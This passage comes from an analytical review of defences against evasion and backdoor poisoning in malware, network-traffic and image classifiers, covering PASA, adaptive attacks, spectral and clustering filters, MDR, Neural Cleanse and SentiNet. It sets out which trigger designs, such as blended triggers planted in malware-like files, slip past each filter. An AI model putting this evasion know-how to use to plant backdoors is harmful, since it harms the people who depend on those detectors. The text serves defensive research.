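For example, if noise changes a flow's raw scores from 3.0 and −1.0 to 2.8 and −0.9, its prediction sensitivity is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

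Bhusal and colleagues measured both sensitivities on 5,000 clean samples and set thresholds that would produce false positive rates of 1, 5 or 10 percent. They call PASA unsupervised because these thresholds require only clean data. But they chose the noise level by testing several on a validation set that included evasive inputs and keeping the one that gave the best detection. The best level varied from 0.05 percent of the range for network traffic to 35 percent for ImageNet.

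A defender who has never seen an attack could not tune the noise in this way, and such settings can greatly affect detection rates. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) could reproduce the published rates of AmI, an older explanation-based detector, only by tuning one parameter separately for each attack.

### Why noise has opposite effects on simple and complex data

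Noise changes the raw scores of evasive images more than those of clean images on MNIST, but generally less on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues attribute this difference to where the images lie in the space of possible inputs.

Handwritten digits are simple and resemble one another, so they occupy a small region of that space. A little noise hardly changes a clean digit's scores, but it pushes an evasive digit out of the region more easily, so the evasive digit's scores change more.

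Clean photographs are more varied and tend to lie close to the boundaries between classes, where noise can change the scores a lot. Attacks push photographs far outside the region the training data covers, where the classifier's scores are wrong but stable. Stronger attacks on CIFAR-10 pushed the images further out, and noise changed the scores even less.

Bhusal and colleagues expect attributions to follow the same pattern as the scores. They show why for a network with a single layer, where each feature i has one weight, wᵢ. With baseline x′, Integrated Gradients then has a simple form:

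IGᵢ(x) = [F(x) − F(x′)] × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)wᵢ / Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)wⱼ

The formula divides the change in the model's output (the bracket) among the features according to each feature's share of the total weighted change from the baseline (the fraction). Bhusal and colleagues conclude that when noise changes the output, the attributions change roughly in proportion.

If this were exactly true of every network, attribution sensitivity would add almost nothing to prediction sensitivity, but in deep networks the two can differ sharply. Against a weak PGD attack on one ImageNet classifier, prediction sensitivity alone had an AUC of 0.82 and attribution sensitivity had 0.35, but combining them gave 0.97. This is good evidence that attributions add useful information, at least on images. They may also add false alarms, since *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for connected devices,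 notes that small input changes can alter explanations even when predictions barely change.

The direction of the change also depends on the attack. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, prediction sensitivity had an AUC of 0.77 against FGSM but only 0.13 against PGD at the same strength. An AUC of 0.13 means that the clean image got a more suspicious score than the evasive one in 87 percent of random pairs, so the PGD images must have responded to noise in the opposite way from what the detector was designed to flag.

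This is a problem for a detector that learns only from clean data, because clean samples show how large a normal change is, but not whether evasive inputs will change more or less than that. A defender could flag unusual changes in both directions, but would then have to accept more false positives or loosen the thresholds.

### Results on network traffic

Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of network traffic recorded in a controlled environment. They merged all the attack types into one malicious class and trained a small neural network with two hidden layers. Besides the attacks already described, they used the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which resembles PGD but starts from the original input instead of a random point nearby, and Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. They compared PASA with U-LOO, a simplified, unsupervised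 form of ML-LOO.

| AUC on CIC-IDS2017 | PASA | U-LOO |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| PGD | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| BIM | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Auto-PGD | 0.97 | 0.63 |

PASA beats U-LOO by a large margin, but U-LOO is a weak baseline. It measures only the spread of the input attributions, while the full ML-LOO also uses the middle layers. U-LOO also computes attributions with Integrated Gradients, although Yang and colleagues had found that hiding one feature at a time worked better. Bhusal and colleagues did not test the study's other three detectors on traffic because they considered them unsuitable for such data.

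As with ML-LOO, a high AUC does not establish the practical detection rate. In the image tests, PASA had an AUC of 0.98 against two strengths of PGD attack on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it detected every image from the stronger attack but only 70.6 percent from the weaker one. Bhusal and colleagues report no detection rates for traffic. They also do not test the two sensitivities separately on traffic, so it is unclear whether attributions contributed to that result.

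The classifier's own quality is uncertain too. The paper puts its accuracy at 99.04 percent in one place and 80.18 percent in another.

Bhusal and colleagues warn that their attacks changed features, not actual traffic, and may have produced flows that cannot exist. As in the earlier tests on device traffic, this could have made detection easier. They encoded categories as zeros and ones, so an attack that slightly changes every feature might set a protocol indicator to 0.03. PASA's noise also creates fractional values, as does the straight path that Integrated Gradients follows from the baseline.

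Speed is less of an obstacle for PASA than for many explanation-based detectors. It took an average of 0.0156 seconds per image on a graphics card, about a third of U-LOO's time. It should run faster on the small traffic classifier, although Bhusal and colleagues give no timing for it.

### Weak spots on images

PASA's results on images vary much more. Its average AUC across attacks ranged from 0.79 on one ImageNet classifier to 0.93 on a CIFAR-10 classifier. On MNIST it averaged 0.83, while MagNet, a detector based on autoencoders, averaged 0.94.

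PASA's average on MNIST includes attacks that it missed almost entirely. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, its AUC was 0.58, and it caught 2.1 percent of evasive digits at a false positive rate of 1 percent, barely better than flagging images at random. Against the weakest version of BIM, its AUC was 0.62 and it caught 3 percent, but it caught every image produced by PGD at the same strength.

Bhusal and colleagues blame the low resolution of the digits, which gives Integrated Gradients fewer features to work with. This can't be the whole explanation, because the digits have the same resolution under PGD. PASA also did well on network flows, which usually have far fewer features than the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The large gap between two such similar attacks suggests that good results against one attack are weak evidence of good results against another.

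PASA is also weak against attacks that keep the total change to an image small. The main experiments limited how much each pixel could change, which lets an attacker alter every pixel a little. When Bhusal and colleagues instead limited the total change, PASA's AUC against PGD on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.59. The other four detectors scored lower, between 0.38 and 0.55. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients may miss such subtle changes.

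### Attacking PASA itself

Unlike most designers of the detectors described so far, Bhusal and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a version of PGD that could pursue extra goals while fooling the classifier, such as keeping the attributions or the raw scores close to those of the original image.

| What the attack imitated | PASA's AUC | Seconds per image |
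|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary PGD) | 0.98 | 0.065 |
| Raw scores | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Attributions | 0.75 | 26.21 |
| Both | 0.69 | 28.33 |

Every attack fooled the classifier on every image, but Bhusal and colleagues still see the results as a sign of PASA's robustness. They argue that keeping the wrong label conflicts with the attacker's other goal, matching the explanation of a correctly labeled image. The attributions of the altered images overlapped with those of the originals by only 43 percent on average, and Bhusal and colleagues conclude that this leaves a difference that PASA can detect.

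Some conflict is likely because Integrated Gradients attributions always sum to the change in output from the baseline, so an attack that changes the output must also change some of the attributions.

PASA measures only how much an input's attributions and raw scores change under noise. It does not compare the attributions with those of the original input, which a defender wouldn't have. An evasive image with a very odd explanation could therefore pass if noise changes its attributions and scores by a normal amount. The adaptive attacks did not directly target these changes, so the AUC of 0.69 may overstate how well PASA would detect attacks that did.

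The time the attacks took and the changes they made to the images are also weak evidence for the claim of robustness. Imitating the raw scores alone took about a third of a second per image and caused about three-quarters of the total drop in AUC. The combined attack was more than 400 times slower than ordinary PGD, but 28 seconds is still a short time for an attacker who needs only one malicious file or flow to get through. It also changed the images only slightly more, with an average overall change of 2.7, compared with 2.6 for ordinary PGD.

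It is also unclear whether an attacker has to defeat both of PASA's checks. Bhusal and colleagues say in one place that PASA flags an input if either sensitivity is abnormal, but in another that it accepts an input if either is normal, in which case an attacker would need to make only one look normal.

PASA's AUC of 0.69 on the images from the combined attack was still higher than that of the other four detectors. MagNet's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.51, and the other three scored between 0.35 and 0.59. But an AUC of 0.69 is not much use in practice, and Bhusal and colleagues do not report how many of these images PASA would catch at a low false positive rate. They also ran no adaptive attack on network traffic, where computing attributions should take an attacker far less computation because the classifier is much smaller than the image classifier. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published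 an independent replication of PASA or a stronger attack on it.

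## Finding poisoned training samples by grouping them on influential features

PASA and the detectors before it examine inputs to a finished classifier. A defender who suspects a backdoor can instead search the training data for poisoned files, remove them and retrain the model. In one test, a simple filter found all 6,000 poisoned files when the trigger used unusual values, but almost none when it used values common in harmless software. Two other, more elaborate methods did better against common values, but neither was tested against the strongest known version of that attack.

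### Why the group is hard to see

The poisoned files in a clean-label attack share a trigger but are otherwise unrelated programs. According to Severi and colleagues (2020), these files create a dense area in the part of feature space that the trigger occupies, and the classifier shifts its decision boundary to fit them. Because the attack depends on this density, defenders could also use it to detect the attack.

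However, the poisoned files are close together only on the trigger features. Suppose a defender rescales every feature to a standard deviation of 1, and the features vary independently. The squared distance between two unrelated files then averages 2 per feature, or 4,702 over the 2,351 features in the first version of EMBER. Two files that share a 16-feature trigger still differ on the other 2,335 features, so their squared distance averages 4,670, only 32 less. Squared distances vary far more than that from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about 137 if the features follow a bell curve.

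If the defender keeps only 32 features and these include the whole trigger, the averages become 64 and 32, and the standard deviation falls to 16. The shared trigger now makes a visible difference of two standard deviations. Real features are not independent or normally distributed, but irrelevant ones still hide the group in the same way.

The defender doesn't know the trigger, so they have to guess which features to keep. They usually choose the features that most influence the classifier, because an attacker who wants to change its decisions has good reason to use them.

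### Two methods from image recognition

Image classifiers offer another way to reduce the number of irrelevant features, because their hidden layers already condense an image into the properties that matter for the decision. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used the activations of these layers to look for poisoned images. They reasoned that a poisoned image and an ordinary one may get the same label for different reasons, which should show in the activations.

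In activation clustering, the defender first trains a network on the untrusted data. The defender then records the last hidden layer's activations for every training image, separates them by label and reduces them to a few dimensions. The k-means algorithm then divides each class into two clusters.

The algorithm produces two clusters whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, so the defender needs another test. Chen and colleagues found that clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves, while a poisoned class split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. They also used the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, and suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. A slower test is to retrain the network without one cluster and check how the new network labels the removed images.

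Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a direction instead of a cluster. If a trigger moves many samples the same way in the hidden layer, the class as a whole will vary unusually strongly along that direction. For a sample with hidden representation h, the outlier score is

s = |(h − h̄) · v|

where h̄ is the average representation of the class and v is the direction in which the class varies most. The defender removes the samples with the highest scores and retrains.

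The method reliably separates clean from poisoned samples under a condition called spectral separability. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned, there must be some threshold that fewer than ε of the clean samples exceed and fewer than ε of the poisoned samples fall below. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the method's scores to models that process program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses them to pick out suspect samples.

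Both methods are less promising against clean-label attacks. Chen and colleagues poisoned their traffic-sign data with stop signs that carried a sticker and a false "speed limit" label, so the network had to respond to both the stop sign and the trigger. In a clean-label attack, the trigger may be the only unusual thing about a poisoned file. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that such samples lie on or near the legitimate data and defeat ordinary spectral filters. Very small triggers can be a problem even when the labels are false. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean images don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel.

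Malware classifiers built from decision trees, such as LightGBM models, have no hidden layers, so a defender needs a substitute for the hidden representation.

### Three filters and 6,000 poisoned files

Severi and colleagues replaced it with the 32 most important input features. They poisoned 6,000 harmless files, 1 percent of the EMBER training set, and then tried to remove them with three filters:

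- **Spectral signatures.** The filter calculated outlier scores on the 32 features and removed the top 15 percent of the files labelled harmless.
- **Density clustering.** An algorithm called HDBSCAN looked for dense groups of any shape, and the filter removed files from each group with a probability that depended on its silhouette score.
- **Isolation forest.** This method builds many trees that split the data at random until each file is alone. Unusual files take fewer splits to separate, so the filter removes those with the shortest average paths.

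An isolation forest can work even when thousands of poisoned files resemble one another, because each tree normally uses a random sample of only 256 files. About 2 percent of the files labelled harmless were poisoned, so a typical sample would contain about five of them, too few to make one another look normal.

Severi and colleagues limited the triggers to 17 features that they could change in real Windows programs. They managed to add one such trigger to 75 of 100 harmless programs, and all 75 still behaved harmlessly in a test environment. Two kinds of trigger gave influential features unusual values, chosen either because they were rare or because they were weak evidence of whether a file was malicious. A blended trigger instead combined values already found together in harmless software.

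The results for LightGBM were very different for rare and blended triggers:

| Filter | Rare trigger: poisoned files removed | Rare trigger: clean files removed | Blended trigger: poisoned files removed | Blended trigger: clean files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 204 | 8,927 |
| Density clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 328 | 45,000 |

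The isolation forest removed every file poisoned with the rare trigger, along with about 4 percent of the clean files labelled harmless. After retraining, the classifier caught 99 percent of triggered malware, up from 59 percent. The filter also removed all 6,000 files poisoned with the other unusual-value trigger. When the classifier was a neural network, the filter again removed every poisoned file for both triggers.

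The number of clean files lost may be even lower than the table shows. The spectral filter's count is always 45,000, exactly 15 percent of 300,000, no matter how many poisoned files it removed. The "clean" column may therefore include poisoned files. If it does, the isolation forest removed only about 5,200 clean files.

All three filters failed against the blended trigger. The isolation forest removed 3.4 percent of the poisoned files and 3.0 percent of the clean ones, which is hardly better than picking files at random. With the neural network, it removed only 175 poisoned files, a smaller share than it removed of the clean files. Density clustering removed more than a quarter of the poisoned files, but also more than a third of the clean ones.

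Spectral signatures failed even against the rare trigger. The filter removed 15 percent of the files and caught 962 of the 6,000 poisoned ones, while removing the same number at random would be expected to catch 900. The features' scales may partly explain this. EMBER includes timestamps in the billions alongside counts of a few dozen, and without rescaling, the direction of greatest variation mostly reflects the features with the largest values. Utomo and colleagues, who rescaled their features, caught between 59 and 98 percent of files with unusual-value triggers by removing only the files with the top 2 percent of scores.

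The isolation forest's success depended on choosing the right features. When Severi and colleagues ran it on all the features, it found about 1 percent of the poisoned files in EMBER, none in a set of Android apps and 12.5 percent in a set of PDF files. This agrees with the distance calculation above, but choosing the 32 features assumed that the attacker would use influential ones.

### What stealth costs the attacker

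The blended trigger was weaker than the two unusual-value triggers in this test. Before any filtering, the backdoored LightGBM model still caught 83 percent of malware carrying the blended trigger, compared with 56 and 59 percent for the other two. Values that are common in harmless software already appear in many training files, so poisoned files have less influence on what the model learns about them than about an unusual combination that appears in almost no other files.

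How much effectiveness blended triggers lose depends on how many features the attacker can change. When Severi and colleagues let the attacker change any feature, 16-feature triggers of all three kinds got more than 99 percent of malware past LightGBM at the same poisoning rate. The neural network detected only 5 percent of malware carrying a 32-feature blended trigger, compared with 12 and 20 percent for the other two kinds. These results suggest that blended triggers had been weak largely because the attacker was limited to 17 features. However, they are feature-space results, and many of EMBER's features are very hard to control in a working program.

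Utomo and colleagues later found that attackers can recover much of the lost strength without changing more features. They compared poisoning randomly chosen harmless files with poisoning harmless files that resemble malware. An isolation forest then searched for the poisoned files using 32 selected features:

| Trigger and files poisoned | Attack success, EMBER 2018 | Poisoned files found | Attack success, EMBER2024 | Poisoned files found |
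|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, random files | 78% | 100% | 16% | 100% |
| Rare, malware-like files | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Blended, random files | 47% | 0.1% | 7% | 1% |
| Blended, malware-like files | 87% | 0% | 72% | 3% |

The attack success rates are for models trained without filtering. If a defender filtered the data with the isolation forest, the 98 and 99 percent rates in the second row would not hold, but the blended attack would be almost as successful as before. Its success rate on EMBER2024 had a standard deviation of 17.5 points over three runs, but even the low end of that range is a serious problem.

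Another way of choosing trigger values nearly removed the trade-off. On EMBER2024, triggers chosen this way and planted in malware-like files had a success rate of 98.9 percent, almost the same as the unusual-value triggers, while the isolation forest found only 10 percent of the poisoned files. These are also feature-space results.

### Global importance and individual explanations

These filters all use a global ranking of how much each feature matters to the classifier over the whole dataset. They apply the same short list of features to every file, rather than examining an explanation for each one. A defender can build this ranking by averaging the size of each feature's attributions, but other measures of importance also work.

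Averaging can hide the trigger features. Suppose a feature has an attribution of −0.80 in 6,000 poisoned files and zero in the other 594,000. Its average absolute attribution is only 0.008, so it would rank below a feature that has an attribution of 0.02 in every file but never determines a verdict. The global approach works only if the trigger features are also important in ordinary files, or if there are enough poisoned files to raise the average.

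Calculating attributions for each file avoids this problem. The −0.80 remains visible for the poisoned files, and a defender can look for files that were classified as harmless for the same unusual reasons.

### Linking files that share the same reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Make Data Reliable*, built a defence called MDR on this idea. It uses SHAP values from a surrogate model, a stand-in for the classifier the defender will eventually deploy:

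1. Discard features that hardly vary. For each remaining file, list the feature-value pairs that push the surrogate strongly towards "harmless".
2. Link every two files, giving the link a weight equal to the number of pairs on both lists.
3. Split the resulting network into communities with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups whose internal links are heavier than chance would produce.
4. Take the pairs that hold each community together, copy them into the feature vectors of known malware and run the model. The community whose pairs lower the malware scores most is the suspicious one.
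5. Work out which combination of pairs is the trigger, and remove every file that contains it.

In a small example, T1, T2 and T3 are the feature-value pairs of a trigger. The defender doesn't know which files are poisoned and sees only the lists:

| File | Pairs that push strongly towards "harmless" |
|---|---|
| Poisoned A | T1, T2, T3, signed |
| Poisoned B | T1, T2, T3, has icon |
| Poisoned C | T1, T2, T3, has version details |
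| Clean D | signed, has icon, has version details |
| Clean E | signed, has icon, has debug data |
| Clean F | signed, has version details, has debug data |

Any two poisoned files share three pairs, and any two clean files share two. A poisoned file and a clean file share at most one, so the Louvain algorithm separates A, B and C from D, E and F. The defender then adds each community's shared pairs to malware with an average score of 0.95. Adding "signed", the only pair common to D, E and F, might lower the average to 0.80, while adding T1, T2 and T3 might lower it to 0.10. The larger drop makes the community of A, B and C suspicious.

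To find the exact trigger, MDR counts the files that contain a combination and divides the count inside the suspicious community by the count outside. In a full-sized dataset, T1 alone might occur in 6,000 files inside and 3,000 outside, for a ratio of 2. All three pairs together might occur in the same 6,000 files inside but only 20 outside, for a ratio of 300. The defender would choose the full combination and remove 6,020 files, 20 of them clean.

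Harmless software contains many natural groups, such as programs from the same company or compiler, and ordinary clustering that filters only by density can't distinguish them from groups of poisoned files. In step 4, MDR therefore also tests whether a group's shared features can make malware look harmless, as a trigger must.

MDR's reported results are much better than those of the three filters. *Make Data Reliable* reports that MDR removed more than 99.0 percent of the poisoned files, with a false positive rate below 0.1 percent, across two datasets and several attack conditions. In the accompanying code, the datasets are EMBER and a collection of PDF files, and the EMBER tests include blended triggers, unusual-value triggers and a dataset with no attack.

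It is important to test MDR on unpoisoned data because some community always has the lowest malware scores, just as k-means always returns two clusters. Without a good rule for when to stop, MDR could flag an ordinary group as an attack and remove it.

The blended trigger may also have been unusually easy for MDR to detect, because Severi and colleagues built it by repeatedly picking the features and values that pushed most strongly towards "harmless", and MDR lists these pairs. An attacker could spread the influence over more features so that few of them appear on the list. Jigsaw Puzzle, a backdoor attack meant to protect only one family of malware, could cause a different problem, because its trigger might hardly change the average score across a varied sample of malware.

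Removing every file that contains the trigger could also discard many clean files if the trigger is common. Severi and colleagues found that their blending method could produce triggers already present in hundreds or thousands of ordinary files. In a dataset with 300,000 clean harmless files, a false positive rate below 0.1 percent means wrongly removing fewer than 300, so MDR's rate could not stay that low for the most common of these triggers.

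Grouping is also hard to scale. Comparing every pair among 300,000 files takes about 45 billion comparisons, and security companies may train on hundreds of times as many files. A company would need to work on subsets of its files or find a way to compare only likely matches.

### Adding clusters in order of loss

In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) returned to global importance but changed how the defender decides which groups to trust. Their method needs no verified clean data, which is expensive in security because experts must check each sample. They first tried an existing method that makes a neural network forget its backdoor and then retrains it on clean data. With a clean set equal to 5 percent of the training data, this only cut attack success from about 65 to 30 percent.

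Their own defence first trains a surrogate decision tree and ranks features by how well they separate malicious from harmless samples. It keeps only the top 4 of about 1,150 features for network traffic, or the top 16 of 2,351 for malware. OPTICS, a density-based algorithm, then groups the samples labelled harmless, sometimes into more than 1,000 clusters.

The defence assumes that the largest cluster is clean, because an attacker can usually plant only a small share of the data. It trains a model on this cluster and all the malicious samples, then measures the model's average loss on each remaining cluster. For a sample labelled harmless with a malware score of p, the loss is −ln(1 − p). A score of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.11, while a score of 0.9 gives 2.30.

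Next, the defence adds the 5 percent of clusters with the lowest loss to the trusted data, retrains the model and measures the losses again. Ordinary clusters should become easier to classify as the model learns about more kinds of harmless software, but a poisoned cluster should remain difficult until the model trains on the trigger itself. In one experiment with about 700 clusters, adding the poisoned cluster to the training data sharply reduced its loss, while adding any of the other high-loss clusters that Severi and colleagues tried hardly changed it.

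In the simplest version, the defender stops after adding 80 percent of the clusters to the training data. Alternatively, the defender can look for clusters whose loss drops unusually far when they are added, using a cut-off of two standard deviations. In either case, the defender can discard the suspicious clusters (filtering) or keep their samples but replace the most important features with values drawn from trusted data (patching).

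### Results on botnet traffic

Severi and colleagues tested the 80 percent rule on CTU-13, a public dataset of botnet traffic, with a tree-based classifier. These are the attack success rates for an unblended trigger:

| Share of training data poisoned | No defence | Filtering | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.70% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.5% | 85.80% | 6.45% | 10.95% |
| 1% | 88.45% | 0.15% | 9.75% |
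| 2% | 85.75% | 0.00% | 9.30% |
| 5% | 79.90% | 0.00% | 10.95% |

Filtering almost eliminated the backdoor and kept the false positive rate at or below 0.21 percent, but it also removed useful data, and the F1 score ranged from 86 to 97 percent. Patching gave a steadier F1 score of 91 to 95 percent but left more of the backdoor in place.

The same filter did not produce a usable neural network. Between 11 and 32 percent of the poisoned samples remained in the trusted data, and the network's F1 score was 46 to 65 percent. The defence can run with any type of classifier, but it works better with some than with others.

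It also worked poorly against a trigger designed to resemble normal traffic. At the 80 percent cut-off, between 31 and 65 percent of these poisoned samples had already entered the tree model's trusted data. The loss-change rule did little better. At 1 percent poisoning, it cut attack success from 51.65 to 39.40 percent, but at 0.1 percent poisoning, attack success rose from 29.75 to 35.80 percent.

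### Results on malware, and patches that made things worse

For the malware tests, Severi and colleagues used LightGBM on a random tenth of EMBER's labelled files. Here the loss-change rule worked much better, including against blended triggers:

| Trigger and share poisoned | No defence | Filtering | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual values, 0.5% | 24.53% | 5.60% | 19.46% |
| Unusual values, 1% | 34.27% | 6.51% | 36.11% |
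| Unusual values, 2% | 59.42% | 6.38% | 47.22% |
| Unusual values, 4% | 98.67% | 7.03% | not reported |
| Blended, 0.5% | 3.89% | 1.37% | 19.86% |
| Blended, 1% | 9.09% | 1.84% | 36.04% |
| Blended, 2% | 19.20% | 1.49% | 36.41% |
| Blended, 4% | 49.04% | 1.45% | not reported |

Filtering kept the blended attack's success rate below 2 percent at every poisoning rate. But this version of the attack was weak even without filtering, succeeding only 9 percent of the time at 1 percent poisoning. The version that Utomo and colleagues planted in malware-like files succeeded 87 percent of the time at the same poisoning rate on EMBER 2018. Choosing malware-like files could also affect the loss ordering, because such files may be hard to classify even without a trigger. Nobody seems to have tested the filter against this stronger attack.

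The false positive rate was also high after filtering. In the 4 percent blended test it was 2.43 percent, more than 20 times the 0.1 percent limit that many uses of malware detection require. The defence probably didn't cause all of this, since the models used only a tenth of the data. But where Severi and colleagues report both options, filtering gave a false positive rate 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points higher than patching. Rare but legitimate programs tend to end up in small, high-loss clusters, and a model that never trains on them is more likely to classify them as malicious.

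Patching often strengthened the attack it was supposed to stop. At 1 percent poisoning, it raised the blended attack's success rate from 9.09 to 36.04 percent. With the simpler 80 percent rule, it raised the success rate of the unusual-value attack at 2 percent poisoning from 59.42 to 68.18 percent.

Severi and colleagues do not establish why this happened. The patches may have replaced ordinary signs of harmlessness but left part of the trigger untouched, which would have made the model rely more on the remaining trigger values to classify the files as harmless. The malware figures average only two runs, but the increase appears at all three poisoning rates for which they report patching the blended attack, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

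The defence depends on attackers using influential features. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could mix in irrelevant features to keep the poisoned files from clustering, though this would probably make the attack less successful. They did not test this.

### Triggers that work without poisoning

Cleaning the training data removes only what the model learned from the poisoned files, but some triggers also work as evasive inputs against a model trained on clean data. Severi and colleagues found that their blended traffic trigger often fooled a neural network that had never trained on poisoned data, and they excluded that case from the scope of their defence.

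Ho, Reddy and colleagues (2022) observed the same effect on EMBER in *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems*. An unpoisoned classifier caught only 3.57 percent of malware carrying one clean-label trigger. Their defence, Nested Training, combines models trained on different parts of the data and doesn't use attributions. It raised detection from 3.57 to 93.2 percent without poisoning, and from 3.42 to 93.2 percent with poisoning. Severi and colleagues note that this approach takes a lot of computation and makes the classifier less accurate.

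### When there are only 30 poisoned files

All the grouping methods need enough poisoned files to form a detectable group. *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attack may succeed with fewer. With 30 carefully chosen poisoned files in EMBER, the attack cut a neural network's detection of malware carrying the trigger to 0.018 percent. An isolation forest removed none of the 30 files but discarded 6,839 clean ones. Activation clustering removed 2 of them, along with 39,343 clean files.

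Tian and colleagues used the isolation forest's default settings and do not mention first reducing the data to influential features, the step on which success had depended in the earlier tests. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that a better-designed filter could work. But 30 files is far below the minimum cluster size of 3,000 that Severi and colleagues used for density clustering, and lowering the minimum that far would produce a great many ordinary groups.

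Tian and colleagues instead made it harder for a few files to have so much influence. Many EMBER features can take a huge range of values, most of them rare, so an attacker needs very few files to determine what the classifier learns about a rare value. Before training, they limited extreme values and merged rare ones with their neighbours. The resulting classifier was still 99.2 percent accurate on clean files, with a false positive rate of 0.74 percent, and small numbers of poisoned files no longer created a working backdoor.

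An attacker who knew about this defence could still succeed by using more poisoned files. With 2,000 poisoned files, the classifier caught 41 percent of triggered malware. The isolation forest now found 1,862 of them, but it also discarded 206,043 clean files and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 88 percent. Activation clustering found only 6, so the small number of poisoned files was not the only reason it had failed before.

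## Recovering the trigger from a finished model

A company that buys a classifier may never see the training data, so it cannot filter out poisoned examples. It can still look for a backdoor in the model itself, usually by searching for a pattern that gives many different inputs the same label. Two methods based on this idea work well on image classifiers but do not transfer easily to malware classifiers. Those usually have only two classes, and modest changes to a malicious file can make even a clean model label it harmless. A newer method removes much of a backdoor without finding the trigger, but the defender then has no direct way to check that it worked.

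### Pasting part of an image onto other images

A trigger has to work on many different images, so if a defender cuts it out of one image and pastes it onto others, the classifier should give those the attacker's label too. Ordinary objects rarely have this effect. For example, pasting a small picture of a wheel onto a photograph of a dog won't usually make the classifier label it "car".

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, built a detector on this difference. It first finds the part of the image that drives the decision, using an attribution method called Grad-CAM. This method works on convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the image some pattern appears. For a class c, Grad-CAM combines the maps Aₖ from a late layer:

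L_c = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The weight αₖ is the average sensitivity of the class's raw score to map k. The resulting heatmap shows the areas that support class c, and SentiNet keeps the areas with at least 15 percent of the maximum intensity. The heatmap often covers the real object as well as the trigger, so SentiNet also makes heatmaps for other classes that parts of the image suggest and subtracts them from the first.

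SentiNet then pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images and counts how many take on the suspicious label. A large region could change labels just by covering the main object, so SentiNet also pastes random noise of the same shape and measures the classifier's confidence. If the classifier stays confident with the noise but changes its answer with the region, the region's content must be responsible. The detector uses only clean images to learn which combinations of these two measurements are normal.

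| Attack | Successful attacks caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in a face-recognition model | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Flower sticker in a road-sign model | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial patch on ImageNet photographs | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Printed patch, filmed next to a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker road-sign result to that network's coarser heatmaps, which probably included areas unrelated to the trigger.

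Grad-CAM heatmaps don't work for malware features. Grad-CAM relies on neighbouring pixels being related, but the order of features in an EMBER vector is arbitrary, and a LightGBM model has no feature maps. A defender could instead use SHAP to pick the most influential features, then copy their values into known malware. MDR does something similar with the features that link a group of training files.

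The result would be harder to interpret than it is for images. A malware classifier has a single "harmless" class, and ordinary evidence for that class, such as a valid signature, should lower the malware score of almost any file. Copying a few such features from a legitimate program might change many verdicts even if the model has no backdoor.

SentiNet's resistance to manipulation also depends on the layout of images. Chou and colleagues could produce almost any heatmap they wanted by adding noise to the whole image, but noise confined to a patch affected the heatmap only near the patch. This limits attackers who use stickers, because they can't alter the rest of the scene, but not malware authors, who can change features throughout a file.

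### Searching for the smallest trigger

SentiNet needs an input that contains the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a search that needs only the model and some correctly labelled clean inputs. The search relies on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut to its target label. Making a model classify every image as a stop sign normally takes large changes to the images, but if "stop sign" is the backdoor's target, adding the small trigger is enough.

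Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that sends all inputs to a given class. It describes the change with a pattern Δ, which holds the new pixel values, and a mask m, which determines how far each pixel moves towards its new value. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it completely. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. For each possible target class t, the search finds the mask and pattern that minimise

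Σₓ ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁

The loss ℓ is small when the model f puts the altered image in class t. The second term, ‖m‖₁, is the sum of the mask's values, so it penalises large triggers. The search adjusts the weight λ as it runs so that the final pattern changes the label of more than 99 percent of the clean images.

This gives one mask size, Sₜ, for each class. Neural Cleanse then checks whether any class has an unusually small one. It calculates the median size M and the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median of the distances |Sₜ − M|. The anomaly index of class t is

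|Sₜ − M| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the mask sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose the mask sizes for five classes are 12, 60, 66, 70 and 75. The median is 66, the distances from it are 54, 6, 0, 4 and 9, and the median distance is 6. The first class has an index of 54 / (1.4826 × 6), or about 6.1, so it is the suspected target.

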